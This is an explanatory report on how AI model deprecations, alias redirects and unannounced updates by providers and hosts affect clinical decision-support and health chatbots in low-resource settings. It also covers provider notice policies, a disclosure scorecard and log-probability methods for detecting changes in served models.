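# How AI model retirements and unannounced updates affect health services in low-resource settings

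## How a clinic comes to depend on a model it does not control

Health services in low-income countries have begun to use tools built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these tools check a clinician's notes during a visit. Others answer questions from patients or community health workers over a messaging app. The clinic or charity that runs the tool usually rents the model from a company abroad. That company retires old models, replaces them and adjusts the ones it keeps, so a tool that its makers tested on one model may later run on another. The makers may get months of warning or none. The strength of the evidence differs greatly across three questions: whether a model change could harm patients in principle, whether it changes the tool's answers, and whether patients have been harmed.

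### From the consulting room to the provider and back

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, runs a well-documented tool of this kind called AI Consult. A clinical officer (a clinician with three years of academic training and a supervised internship) types a sick child's symptoms into the electronic record. Each time the officer moves to the next field, the record system sends the notes so far, without the patient's identifiers, to the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the officer may open, and red triggers a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an average response time of under three seconds and over 8,000 calls to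 the model a day.

In a Michigan Public report (2026), Njeri, a clinician at Penda, recalls a child who "would have just gone home" without the tool. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. The case suggests how much a single alert can affect a patient's care, though one case cannot show how often the tool helps.

Several parties handle the note, and each can change what the officer sees. The officer decides what to type and when. Some of Penda's clinicians used to write up visits afterwards, so the advice arrived after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. Penda is the deployer, the organisation that runs a health tool on a model it did not train. It writes the prompt, which is the set of standing instructions sent with each note. Adding an example to the prompt can change an alert from yellow to red.

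The software vendor, EasyClinic, controls the screen and the rules for when the system calls the model. Two faults in the system were unrelated to the model. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert triggered a fresh check of a half-written note, which could bring up another red alert, and so on. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that in a later randomised trial, a configuration error in the record system switched the tool on for some officers who were supposed to work without it.

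The host is the company that runs the model on its machines and serves it over the internet. A deployer's software reaches the model through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends back the model's answer. The provider is the company that trained the model and sells access to it. OpenAI is both host and provider for Penda, but other deployers may rent an OpenAI model from Microsoft's Azure or an Anthropic model from Amazon's Bedrock. The choice of host can affect what content is filtered and how long a model stays available. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared nine providers and seven hosts and found that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

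The answer then returns by the same route, and the officer decides what to do with it. Penda can retrain its staff, rewrite its prompt and ask its vendor for changes, but it buys GPT-4o through the ordinary commercial API, on terms that OpenAI sets.

### Names for versions, and for their end

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. OpenAI offers snapshots so that developers can keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Pinning means calling the snapshot by its identifier instead of using the alias. In 2023, OpenAI explained that it allows pinning because most measures improve with a new release, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". A post on its developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*,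 quotes this explanation.

It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6, in the same format, is a snapshot. Research reports can also be imprecise about versions. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model in their trial as GPT-4o, "May 2025 release", but the GPT-4o snapshots on OpenAI's retirement lists date from May, August and November 2024, so a reader cannot tell which snapshot the trial tested.

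Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired on a given date. Retirement, which OpenAI calls shutdown, is when the model stops working. Until then, a deprecated model works as before. OpenAI announced the deprecation of GPT-4o's remaining snapshots on 14 October 2026 and set their shutdown for 14 January 2027. A fine-tuned version, which a deployer has trained further on its own examples, is retired on the same day as its base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also uses the label "legacy" for models that no longer receive updates and have no shutdown date yet, though developers should expect one.

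Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour that no disclosure ties to a named version and an effective date. Even a small unannounced change to a filter counts if it materially affects what users get, but a complete retraining under a new name does not.

### Where a change can happen

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes by where in the service they occur. At the model layer, the provider or host alters the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, through retraining, fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing. For example, two hosts, Together AI and Groq, serve gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download. Together AI discloses that it uses a reduced-precision format, MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. If a clinic moved its chatbot from one host to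 the other for a better price, the model name would stay the same, but the chatbot might answer a borderline dosing question differently. This risk is plausible, but Abraham and Bucknall did not measure any such difference.

The system layer is everything the host or provider adds around the weights, including hidden instructions, safety filters, request routing and document retrieval. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights for each model identifier, but warns that changes to the router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Retrieval is especially important for health tools. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 24 November 2026 the company released healthcare configurations of several models that search a dedicated index of medical sources whenever they search the web. If OpenAI adds a guideline to that index or removes one, a clinic's answers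 on malaria treatment could change without any change to the model.

At the surface layer, the chat product and the API can change separately. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). A nurse who looked things up with GPT-4o in ChatGPT lost access that day, while a record system that called it through the API did not. Settings can differ too. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding product, Claude Code, and reversed the decision a month later, without changing the API. A ministry official who tries out a model in a chat window has therefore not tested what the ministry's software will get through the API.

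### A retirement, a moved alias and an undisclosed change

People often speak of all these events as "the model changed", but a deployer experiences them quite differently.

When a provider announces a retirement, it emails the deployer a date and usually the name of a suggested replacement. The notice can be unclear: in the forum post *Clarification needed*, a developer running a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini in production could not tell whether it also covered the alias. It did, according to OpenAI's current list. If nobody acts, requests usually fail from the retirement date on. At Penda, staff would probably notice within minutes, because the green tick that normally confirms the tool is working would not appear. Abraham and Bucknall note that Groq automatically moves requests for older Llama models to newer variants rather than letting them fail, so the deployer gets an answer from a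 different model.

When a provider points an alias to a different model snapshot, the change causes no error. The deployer's code and the model's name stay the same, and the only sign may be a line in a changelog. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed the alias of a speech-to-text model, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, to a snapshot from December 2025. From then on, any health line that used that alias to transcribe callers' questions was using the new snapshot. OpenAI announced the change and kept the old snapshot available under its dated name. Aliases can move often. The Chinese provider DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

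When a provider changes something without disclosing it or changing the model's name, the deployer sees only the model's answers. If red alerts at a clinic rise by a fifth in one week, the cause could be a change by the provider or the host, the vendor's latest release, a colleague's edit to the prompt, or the start of the malaria season. Pinning the model version does not identify the cause, because it fixes the weights but the system around them can still change.

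Companies sometimes disclose changes to a model whose name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a bug that degraded how both models understood images, and advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A clinic that had tested either model on photographs of skin lesions on 23 September would have needed to repeat its tests, but might not have known this unless someone there read the changelog.

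Documents alone cannot establish how common undisclosed model updates are. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documentation and standard API access, and they say they cannot see inside a provider's systems. They show that an outsider cannot check whether the model now being served is the one the provider evaluated. They do not show how often models changed or whether any patient was worse off.

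### What is particular to low-resource health systems

Everything so far applies equally to a hospital in Toronto. The clearest difference in low-resource settings is that fewer trained people are available to check the model's answers. Agweyu and colleagues cite figures of about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, against an average of 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Clinical officers often make complex decisions with no senior colleague to consult. The gap is wider for health workers with less training. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, built a WhatsApp assistant on GPT-4 for community health workers, known as ASHAs, in Rajasthan, India. ASHAs start with three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors have 18 months, and each covers several villages. The ASHAs came to treat the assistant as an authority. If a new version gets wrong what the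 old one got right, fewer people can catch the error before it affects a patient. Rural clinics in rich countries are short of staff too, but seldom as severely.

Engineers are harder to count, and the evidence is indirect. Microsoft Research staff helped build ASHABot, and OpenAI gave Penda technical guidance on using its API. Penda has its own IT team and years of experience with digital records, so it is probably better placed than most clinics. A small practice in a rich country may have no engineer either, but it can more easily pay a vendor that has one.

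Temporary funding also contributes to this dependence. A Gates Foundation grant paid for the Penda trial, and OpenAI funded the earlier study and supplied computing credits. Running the model cost only about four US cents a patient in the trial, but testing it was expensive, and the earlier study alone used 108 physicians to rate visits. Outside funders covered this testing, which has to be repeated whenever the model changes, and AI providers do not schedule retirements around grants. What happens after a grant ends is poorly documented. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) covers four health chatbot pilots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria but leaves out sustainable financing because the pilots offered few lessons about it. Pilot funding also runs out in rich countries, but a public budget or an insurer is more likely to take over there.

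Working in a local language adds steps that a model change can break. In ASHABot's pilot, the translation step used the Hindi verb for standing upright in "HB stands for" (HB is haemoglobin), and it turned "ASHA", the workers' own title, into the English word "hope". To work around such errors, the team fed the model both the Hindi question and its English translation, added a small dictionary for misheard words such as the contraceptive Antara, and switched from Microsoft's translator to GPT-4 after its partner charity had compared 26 answers. These fixes addressed mistakes that particular models made in the spring of 2024. OpenAI later scheduled the remaining GPT-4 snapshots for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and the workarounds may not suit a successor. Speakers of smaller European languages have the same problem, but they are more likely to have a clinician at hand who also reads English.

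Finally, much of the local medical knowledge is in the prompt or its accompanying documents. Agweyu and colleagues point out that most training data come from high-income health systems, so Penda's prompt includes a summary of the relevant guidelines and worked examples of red, yellow and green responses. ASHABot draws on the Indian government's seven-part training module for ASHAs. Hospitals everywhere write local rules into their software, but the more local practice differs from what the model learned in training, the more a clinic relies on the model to follow the prompt. How closely it does so can change from one version to the next.

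Korom and colleagues call AI Consult "model-agnostic", which is fair in that the software can run on any general model in place of GPT-4o, but they also report hundreds of design decisions, many of which they settled by watching GPT-4o at work in Penda's clinics. A replacement has to perform as well with this clinic's patients, in its language, with its drug list and within its workflow, and general medical skill is only part of that. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because advice is useless once the patient has left the room, and GPT-6 Luna, the replacement that OpenAI recommends, is a reasoning model. It may well be fast enough, but Penda could only find out by testing it on its own system. Early versions of AI Consult also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed Penda's way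 of working too much, so the team loosened the threshold. A newer model that spots more of these gaps could score higher on a medical examination and still do worse at Penda, because clinicians who see too many red alerts begin to ignore them.

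## What providers promise about versions, notice and retirement

OpenAI gave Penda and every other API user of GPT-4o 92 days, until 14 January 2027, to test and install a successor. The large providers publish their rules on notice and retirement on their websites. These pages are good evidence of what a company has promised, but weaker evidence of what it will do next year, because the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic has.

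### How much notice, and how long a life

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Specialised variants, such as models adapted for chat or coding, get three months. A preview, a model released for early trial, may get only about two weeks. OpenAI states no minimum life for any model, but the dates in its model names give an idea of how long models actually last. The last GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024 and will stop after nearly 26 months. GPT-5 stops on 11 December 2026 after 16 months, and GPT-5.4 nano is due to stop on 1 April 2027 after just over 12 months.

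Anthropic does state a minimum in *Model deprecations*. It will not retire Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, before 9 November 2027, and its other current models have similar dates a year after launch. The notice period is short, at 60 days. In a late 2024 version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, except for its little-used first models. It gave six months for Claude 2 in January 2025, but 76 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that August. It has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. The latest, of Claude Opus 4.5, was announced on 23 November 2026 for 22 January 2027, so deployers have to choose, test and install a replacement over Christmas and New Year.

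Google sells its Gemini models through Google Cloud and the Gemini API, which have different rules. Google Cloud sets a retirement date for a stable model once its successor is out, and closes the old model to new users a month before that date. Its listed dates suggest that models stay available for at least a year. For example, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* has a release date of 21 July 2026 and a retirement date of "July 21, 2027 or later". Google Cloud can also postpone a retirement. In mid-2025 it listed Gemini 2.5 Pro for retirement on 17 June 2026, and it later changed this to no earlier than 16 October. The Gemini API is meant for individual developers and small teams as well as companies. In February 2026 Google gave its users more than three months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it gave much shorter notice for some later models.

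Hosts add their own rules. Under Azure rules from GPT-4o's early days, Microsoft gave customers 60 days to try a new model before upgrading them to it. DigitalOcean, a smaller host, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust this for OpenAI or Anthropic models to match the provider's schedule.

| Service | Minimum notice | Minimum life | When the date arrives | Fine-tuned models |
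|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Calls fail | End with the base model |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | About a year from launch | Calls fail | No rule on its deprecations page |
| Google's Gemini API | None stated in its release notes | None stated in its release notes | Some calls fail, others go to a newer model | Tuning ended in May 2025 |
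| Google Cloud | Date set once a successor is out; closed to new users one month before | About a year, judging by listed dates | Calls fail | Available for some models; no new tuning in the last month |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days to try a successor before an upgrade | New customers lose access after 12 months | Automatic upgrade for some deployments; calls to a retired model fail | Covered in Microsoft's retirement schedules |

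### GPT-4o leaves the API

The January retirement covers the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all of them. Under OpenAI's policy, deployers should get six months' notice for generally available models like these, but they got three. The policy allows a faster timeline where safety or compliance requires one, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason in this case. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both got the full six months, so GPT-4o looks like an exception.

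Some people did plan around the policy. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked what would happen to models built on GPT-4.1 mini, and another replied that there would probably be six months' notice. That estimate was a reasonable reading of the policy, but it was off by three months.

OpenAI also changes which replacement models it recommends. In August 2026 it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and by December it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same shutdown date. A ministry that had begun testing the recommended model in June could still complete the migration, since GPT-5.6 Sol has no retirement date yet. But it would then be using a model that OpenAI no longer recommends as the replacement, and might have to migrate again sooner.

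On 3 June 2026 OpenAI also announced the end of two tools that help developers switch models. These were its Evals platform, where developers could store test questions and score a model's answers, and reusable prompts, which let developers keep their instructions on OpenAI's servers. Both were due to end on 30 November. A deployer that kept its clinical test set in Evals had to move it before using it to compare GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna. Losing the tools matters little to a team with a software engineer, but replacing them could take a good part of the 92 days for a charity whose contractor set everything up in 2024 and then left.

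According to Digital Matters, GPT-6 Luna costs less per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) than any of the four models it replaces. But it reasons by default, so it can still cost more in total and break older code. None of this shows that Luna gives worse medical advice than GPT-4o, and it may well give better advice. OpenAI recommends that developers run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching.

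### Why a fine-tuned model goes with its base

Fine-tuning matters most to deployers whose needs are furthest from the average user's. Suppose a health ministry collects 5,000 questions in Chichewa about childhood illness, has nurses write answers that follow national guidelines, and pays OpenAI to train GPT-4o further on them. Training shifts the model's weights slightly, so that it answers in better Chichewa and follows the national dosing table. These adjustments are specific to the original weights and would not work if added to a different model. The adjusted model stays on OpenAI's machines, while the ministry holds the 5,000 questions and answers and a model name to use when sending requests.

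When OpenAI stops serving GPT-4o, it stops serving the ministry's fine-tuned version on the same day. This is partly technical and partly a choice, since a provider could keep an old base model running only for the versions fine-tuned from it. OpenAI used to do this. A developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum, gives September 2024 as the end of one GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot and 23 October 2026 as the end of its fine-tuned versions.

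OpenAI is ending fine-tuning, so the ministry cannot take the usual step of training the next model on its questions and answers. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not called a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new training jobs from everyone else. On 14 January it will retire the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, the last OpenAI models that developers could fine-tune themselves. Digital Matters concludes that existing fine-tuned models have no OpenAI base model left to move to.

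Google did the same earlier on one of its two services, the Gemini API, where it shut down the last model that users could tune in May 2025. Google Cloud still offers tuning. It extended tuning to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The ministry could therefore move its examples to Google Cloud, but it would need a new contract, new code and a full retest. Penda's AI Consult and ASHABot would be easier to move, because any model can use their prompts and documents.

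One developer on the forum urged OpenAI not to shut down fine-tuned models that "many of us spent disproportionate amounts of time tweaking to our needs". Nobody in the thread mentions a health service, and forum complaints cannot show how many tools lost a model this way.

### When an old name brings a new model

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a call to a retired model fails. On the Gemini API, Google has started redirecting some requests to newer models instead. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and, the same day, began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning. Gemini 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it through the end of December. Google also began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash that day.

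On 18 September Google restricted the older Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but told developers that the models were "not deprecated". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2 November. From 1 December it redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the new models' prices. On 15 December Google will retire Gemini 4 Argon in the same way, nine weeks after releasing it on 13 October as its most capable model.

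Pinning protects a deployer only while the host keeps serving the same version under the pinned name. Deployers that called gemini-2.5-pro could not have chosen a more specific name, because Google Cloud lists that name as both the alias and the stable version it points to. Names that include a date can also be redirected. In May 2025, Google pointed gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a preview from March, to the version released in May.

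Google announced each of these with a name and a date, so none is a silent update. The same is largely true of DeepSeek's ten releases under the name deepseek-chat, which Abraham and Bucknall traced through the company's public release notes. DeepSeek said it made one such change for backward compatibility, so that developers could get the newer model without changing their code. This is convenient for most software, but if a tool was tested for use with patients on a particular model, the test results stop applying even though the code is the same.

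For Penda, a failed call is probably better than an answer from an untested newer model, since the clinical officer can see that the tool is down and carries on with the visit as before. For a messaging service that answers a mother's question at night, with no nurse on duty, an untested model may do less harm than silence. Google makes this choice for the deployer unless the deployer acts first.

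Rerouting does not guarantee that the software keeps working, either. Google lists several breaking changes between Gemini 2.5 and its successors, including the removal of sampling parameters such as temperature, a setting that developers lower to get more consistent answers to the same question. Anthropic removed the same settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes them now returns an error. A deployer that wrote "temperature zero" into its clinical safety file would have to change the file as well as the code.

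### One model, several end dates

A model's retirement date depends on where the deployer rents it. Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it on its own API. Abraham and Bucknall found a longer gap for command-r-03-2024, which the Canadian provider Cohere retired on its own API in September 2025 and Amazon kept serving until August 2026.

A cloud platform can also retire a model before its developer does. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft set 31 March 2026 as the end of GPT-4o on Azure's standard (pay-as-you-go) deployments and began upgrading customers automatically on 9 March. Other deployment types had until 1 October. OpenAI will serve its last GPT-4o snapshots until January 2027. A clinic on a standard Azure deployment therefore had to stop using GPT-4o more than nine months before a clinic that bought directly from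 OpenAI.

Model availability can differ even between Google's two services. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as available, five weeks after the Gemini API began sending requests for that name to another model. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked which of two pages was correct, because one gave no shutdown date for the model and the other gave 20 October 2026.

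The practical problem for a small deployer is knowing which company's retirement schedule applies. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model on its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to look up the dates themselves. Many health charities get their models through a vendor, so the email goes to the vendor.

### Why companies retire models, and what Anthropic keeps

Providers have sound reasons for retiring models. An available model has to stay in the memory of expensive chips, however few requests it gets. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to how many it serves. Google cited capacity when it closed Gemini 2.5 to new users. OpenAI has cited declining use of old models, and in an April 2026 email it added reliability and simpler choices for developers. One developer on the forum replied that taking away a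 model people depend on achieves "the exact opposite" of reliability. Both have a point, since OpenAI is referring to its whole service and the developer to one product.

The other reason is safety. A provider that discovers a model gives dangerous advice about, say, paracetamol in small children should not wait six months to act. A rule that kept every model unchanged for five years would also preserve its faults. But safety does not explain most of the retirements described here, which follow a schedule and for which providers cite no particular fault.

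A health service whose tool has to pass an ethics board, a pilot and a ministry's approval is likely to be among the last users of any model, when falling demand makes that model a candidate for retirement. This is an inference from the providers' stated reasons for retiring models, and nobody has published figures on it.

Beyond its retirement schedule, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released. This is of almost no use to a deployer at present, because the weights stay with Anthropic and a clinic cannot call a preserved model. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again "someday" and "in some form", but gives no date. The commitment might matter after an incident, if investigators wanted to know what a retired model would have told a patient, though only Anthropic could run the model. The company's motives include users' needs, researchers'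 loss of access and the possible welfare of the models themselves.

OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, which is closer to what a clinic needs. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI publishes no price. A 16-clinic network probably can't afford machines reserved for it alone, but a large funder buying for many deployers at once might have a better chance.

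### What an outsider can check

If a deployer has pinned its model, the retirement date is a year away and nothing has been announced, can it confirm that it is still getting the model it tested? Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, addresses a version of this question for the whole industry. It asks 29 questions about the nine providers and four more about the seven hosts, covering version names, changelogs, retirement rules, safety reports, reproducibility and whether outsiders may monitor the service.

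The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. All nine use version names or dates in their APIs, and five document a snapshot that a deployer can pin. Only the two already mentioned map their aliases to snapshots. No provider lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluation.

OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for systems named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers use a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07 through the API, and OpenAI does not state which of the tested systems, if either, that snapshot is. Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the model it released. It stated that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, though some of the figures are the highest across several internal versions. Deployers still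 cannot verify this statement either. The API's reply includes the model's name, but the provider fills that in, and no one outside the company can confirm that the weights, hidden instructions and filters behind the name match those in the report.

The host Replicate labels each deployed model with a content hash, a code computed from the model's files that changes whenever the files change. Someone who notes the hash during testing can check later that the same files are still in use. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host, and they propose triggers that would oblige companies to disclose changes.

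One person scored the providers for the Scorecard, and a co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore them, so a one-point difference between two companies means little. The zeros are more reliable, because for each one the pair searched documentation, archived pages and software references for a counterexample. Abraham and Bucknall note that a low score reflects missing disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, so the shortfall is in verifying tests rather than running them.

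These documents also cannot show whether a model's behaviour changed. Google's notice of 8 October shows that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to another model, but a deployer cannot tell from it whether any answer about malaria changed. To find out, the deployer has to test the live service repeatedly with the same questions.

Contracts can hinder such tests. By Abraham and Bucknall's reading, six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid customers to use their models to build competing products, and these clauses could be read to cover comparative testing. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

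OpenAI and Anthropic both urge customers to test replacement models, and neither seems likely to sue a Nairobi clinic, which is not a rival laboratory, for doing so. The legal risk is greater for groups that would test models on behalf of many clinics and publish the results, such as a university, a regulator's contractor or a non-profit that compares models in African languages. These groups may need permission from the companies whose models they test, and in poor countries they may be the only ones with the staff to do the testing.

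## What monitoring of live services shows about unannounced changes

A deployer that suspects its model has changed can resend an old question and compare the answers. A different answer doesn't prove that the model changed, because a language model often words its answer differently even when it hasn't changed. A child-health line might advise "plenty of fluids" on Monday and "small sips, often" on Tuesday, and both answers could come from the same model snapshot. To detect a change, an outsider has to show that the answers differ by more than they normally do.

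### Why the same question gets different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. A model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token it knows, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose only two words are in the running, "rest" with a score of 2 and "fluids" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "rest" 73% of the time. At 0.1, it picks "rest" more than 99.9% of the time.

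The other part is accidental, and it remains even at temperature zero. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the rest of the batch slightly affects how the chips round their arithmetic. Two successive requests may also go to different chips. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks. The probability of each possible first token fluctuated around a steady average.

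*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two distributions. P is the distribution of answers on the day the clinic tested its tool, and Q is the distribution today. An outside tester sees only samples from each and has to decide whether P = Q. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and reducing one error usually increases the other unless the tester collects more samples.

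### Reading the probabilities behind one token

Some services return the probabilities behind an answer along with the answer. They report these probabilities as natural logarithms, so 0 means certainty, −0.5 means about 61% and −1.5 means about 22%. Chauvin and colleagues used these numbers to build a very cheap test.

The monitor sends "x" and asks for a single token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Services return between 5 and 20 of them. It repeats this N times in each of two periods. If a candidate is missing from one reply, the monitor fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher. It then averages each candidate's log probability within each period, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

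S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of candidate tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second periods. The example below uses invented figures for two candidate tokens and three requests on each day.

| | "Hello" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's readings | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.46, −1.50, −1.54 |
| Monday's average | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Friday's readings | −0.68, −0.70, −0.72 | −1.17, −1.20, −1.23 |
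| Friday's average | −0.70 | −1.20 |
| Distance | 0.20 | 0.30 |

S is the average of 0.20 and 0.30, or 0.25. To judge whether that is more than noise, the monitor runs a permutation test, which splits the six replies at random into two groups of three and computes S again. If nothing changed between Monday and Friday, it doesn't matter which day a reply came from, so a random split should often give an S as large as the real one. There are 20 ways to assign three replies to each day. Only the real split and the same split with the days swapped reach 0.25, so the p-value, the share of splits with an S at least as large as the real one, is 2 in 20, or 0.10. That is weak evidence, but only because there are so few replies. With ten replies on each day, there are 184,756 possible splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

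The same shift would be hard to spot from the replies alone. The chance of "Hello" fell from about 61% to 50%, and someone who saw only the chosen word would need roughly 300 replies from each day to detect the drop reliably.

Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change that might affect its medical advice. Retraining or compressing a model usually shifts all its weights, so a change aimed at one subject should also affect its responses to unrelated prompts. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on five small open-weight models. They made 290 altered copies by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

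They compared log-probability tracking with two alternatives, using a score on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect detection. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915. Tracking the model's marks on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and the test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clear advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its price. Sampling once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices costs $332 with the algebra questions, $146 with Gao and colleagues' test and $0.14 with log probabilities, which is about what Penda's trial spent on the model for three or four patients.

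The largest model in the laboratory tests had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model has. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little. None of the altered copies was quantized, though a host might well use quantization to save money.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then tried the method on commercial services. They queried 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. An endpoint is one model as served by one company.

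The researchers could not confirm which alarms were correct, so they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly readings with the 24 before it. A change counted only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so the shift in the example above would not have counted. With this rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

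| Company | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
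| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A charity might choose such a model because its weights are public and a downloaded copy cannot change. But if the charity uses a copy run by a hosting service, the model's output also depends on the host's software, hardware and choice of numerical precision.

The result for OpenAI is good news for a deployer like Penda, which buys GPT-4o directly. The endpoints without a detected change included a pinned GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, monitored between June and December 2025. But even with no changes detected in 6.9 years of combined observation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

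Azure's four endpoints had two suspected changes, at least one of them on GPT-4o. A clinic that uses GPT-4o through Microsoft may therefore see changes that a clinic using it through OpenAI does not, but two events are too few to establish this. Microsoft also upgrades some deployments automatically under published rules, so the monitor may have detected an announced upgrade.

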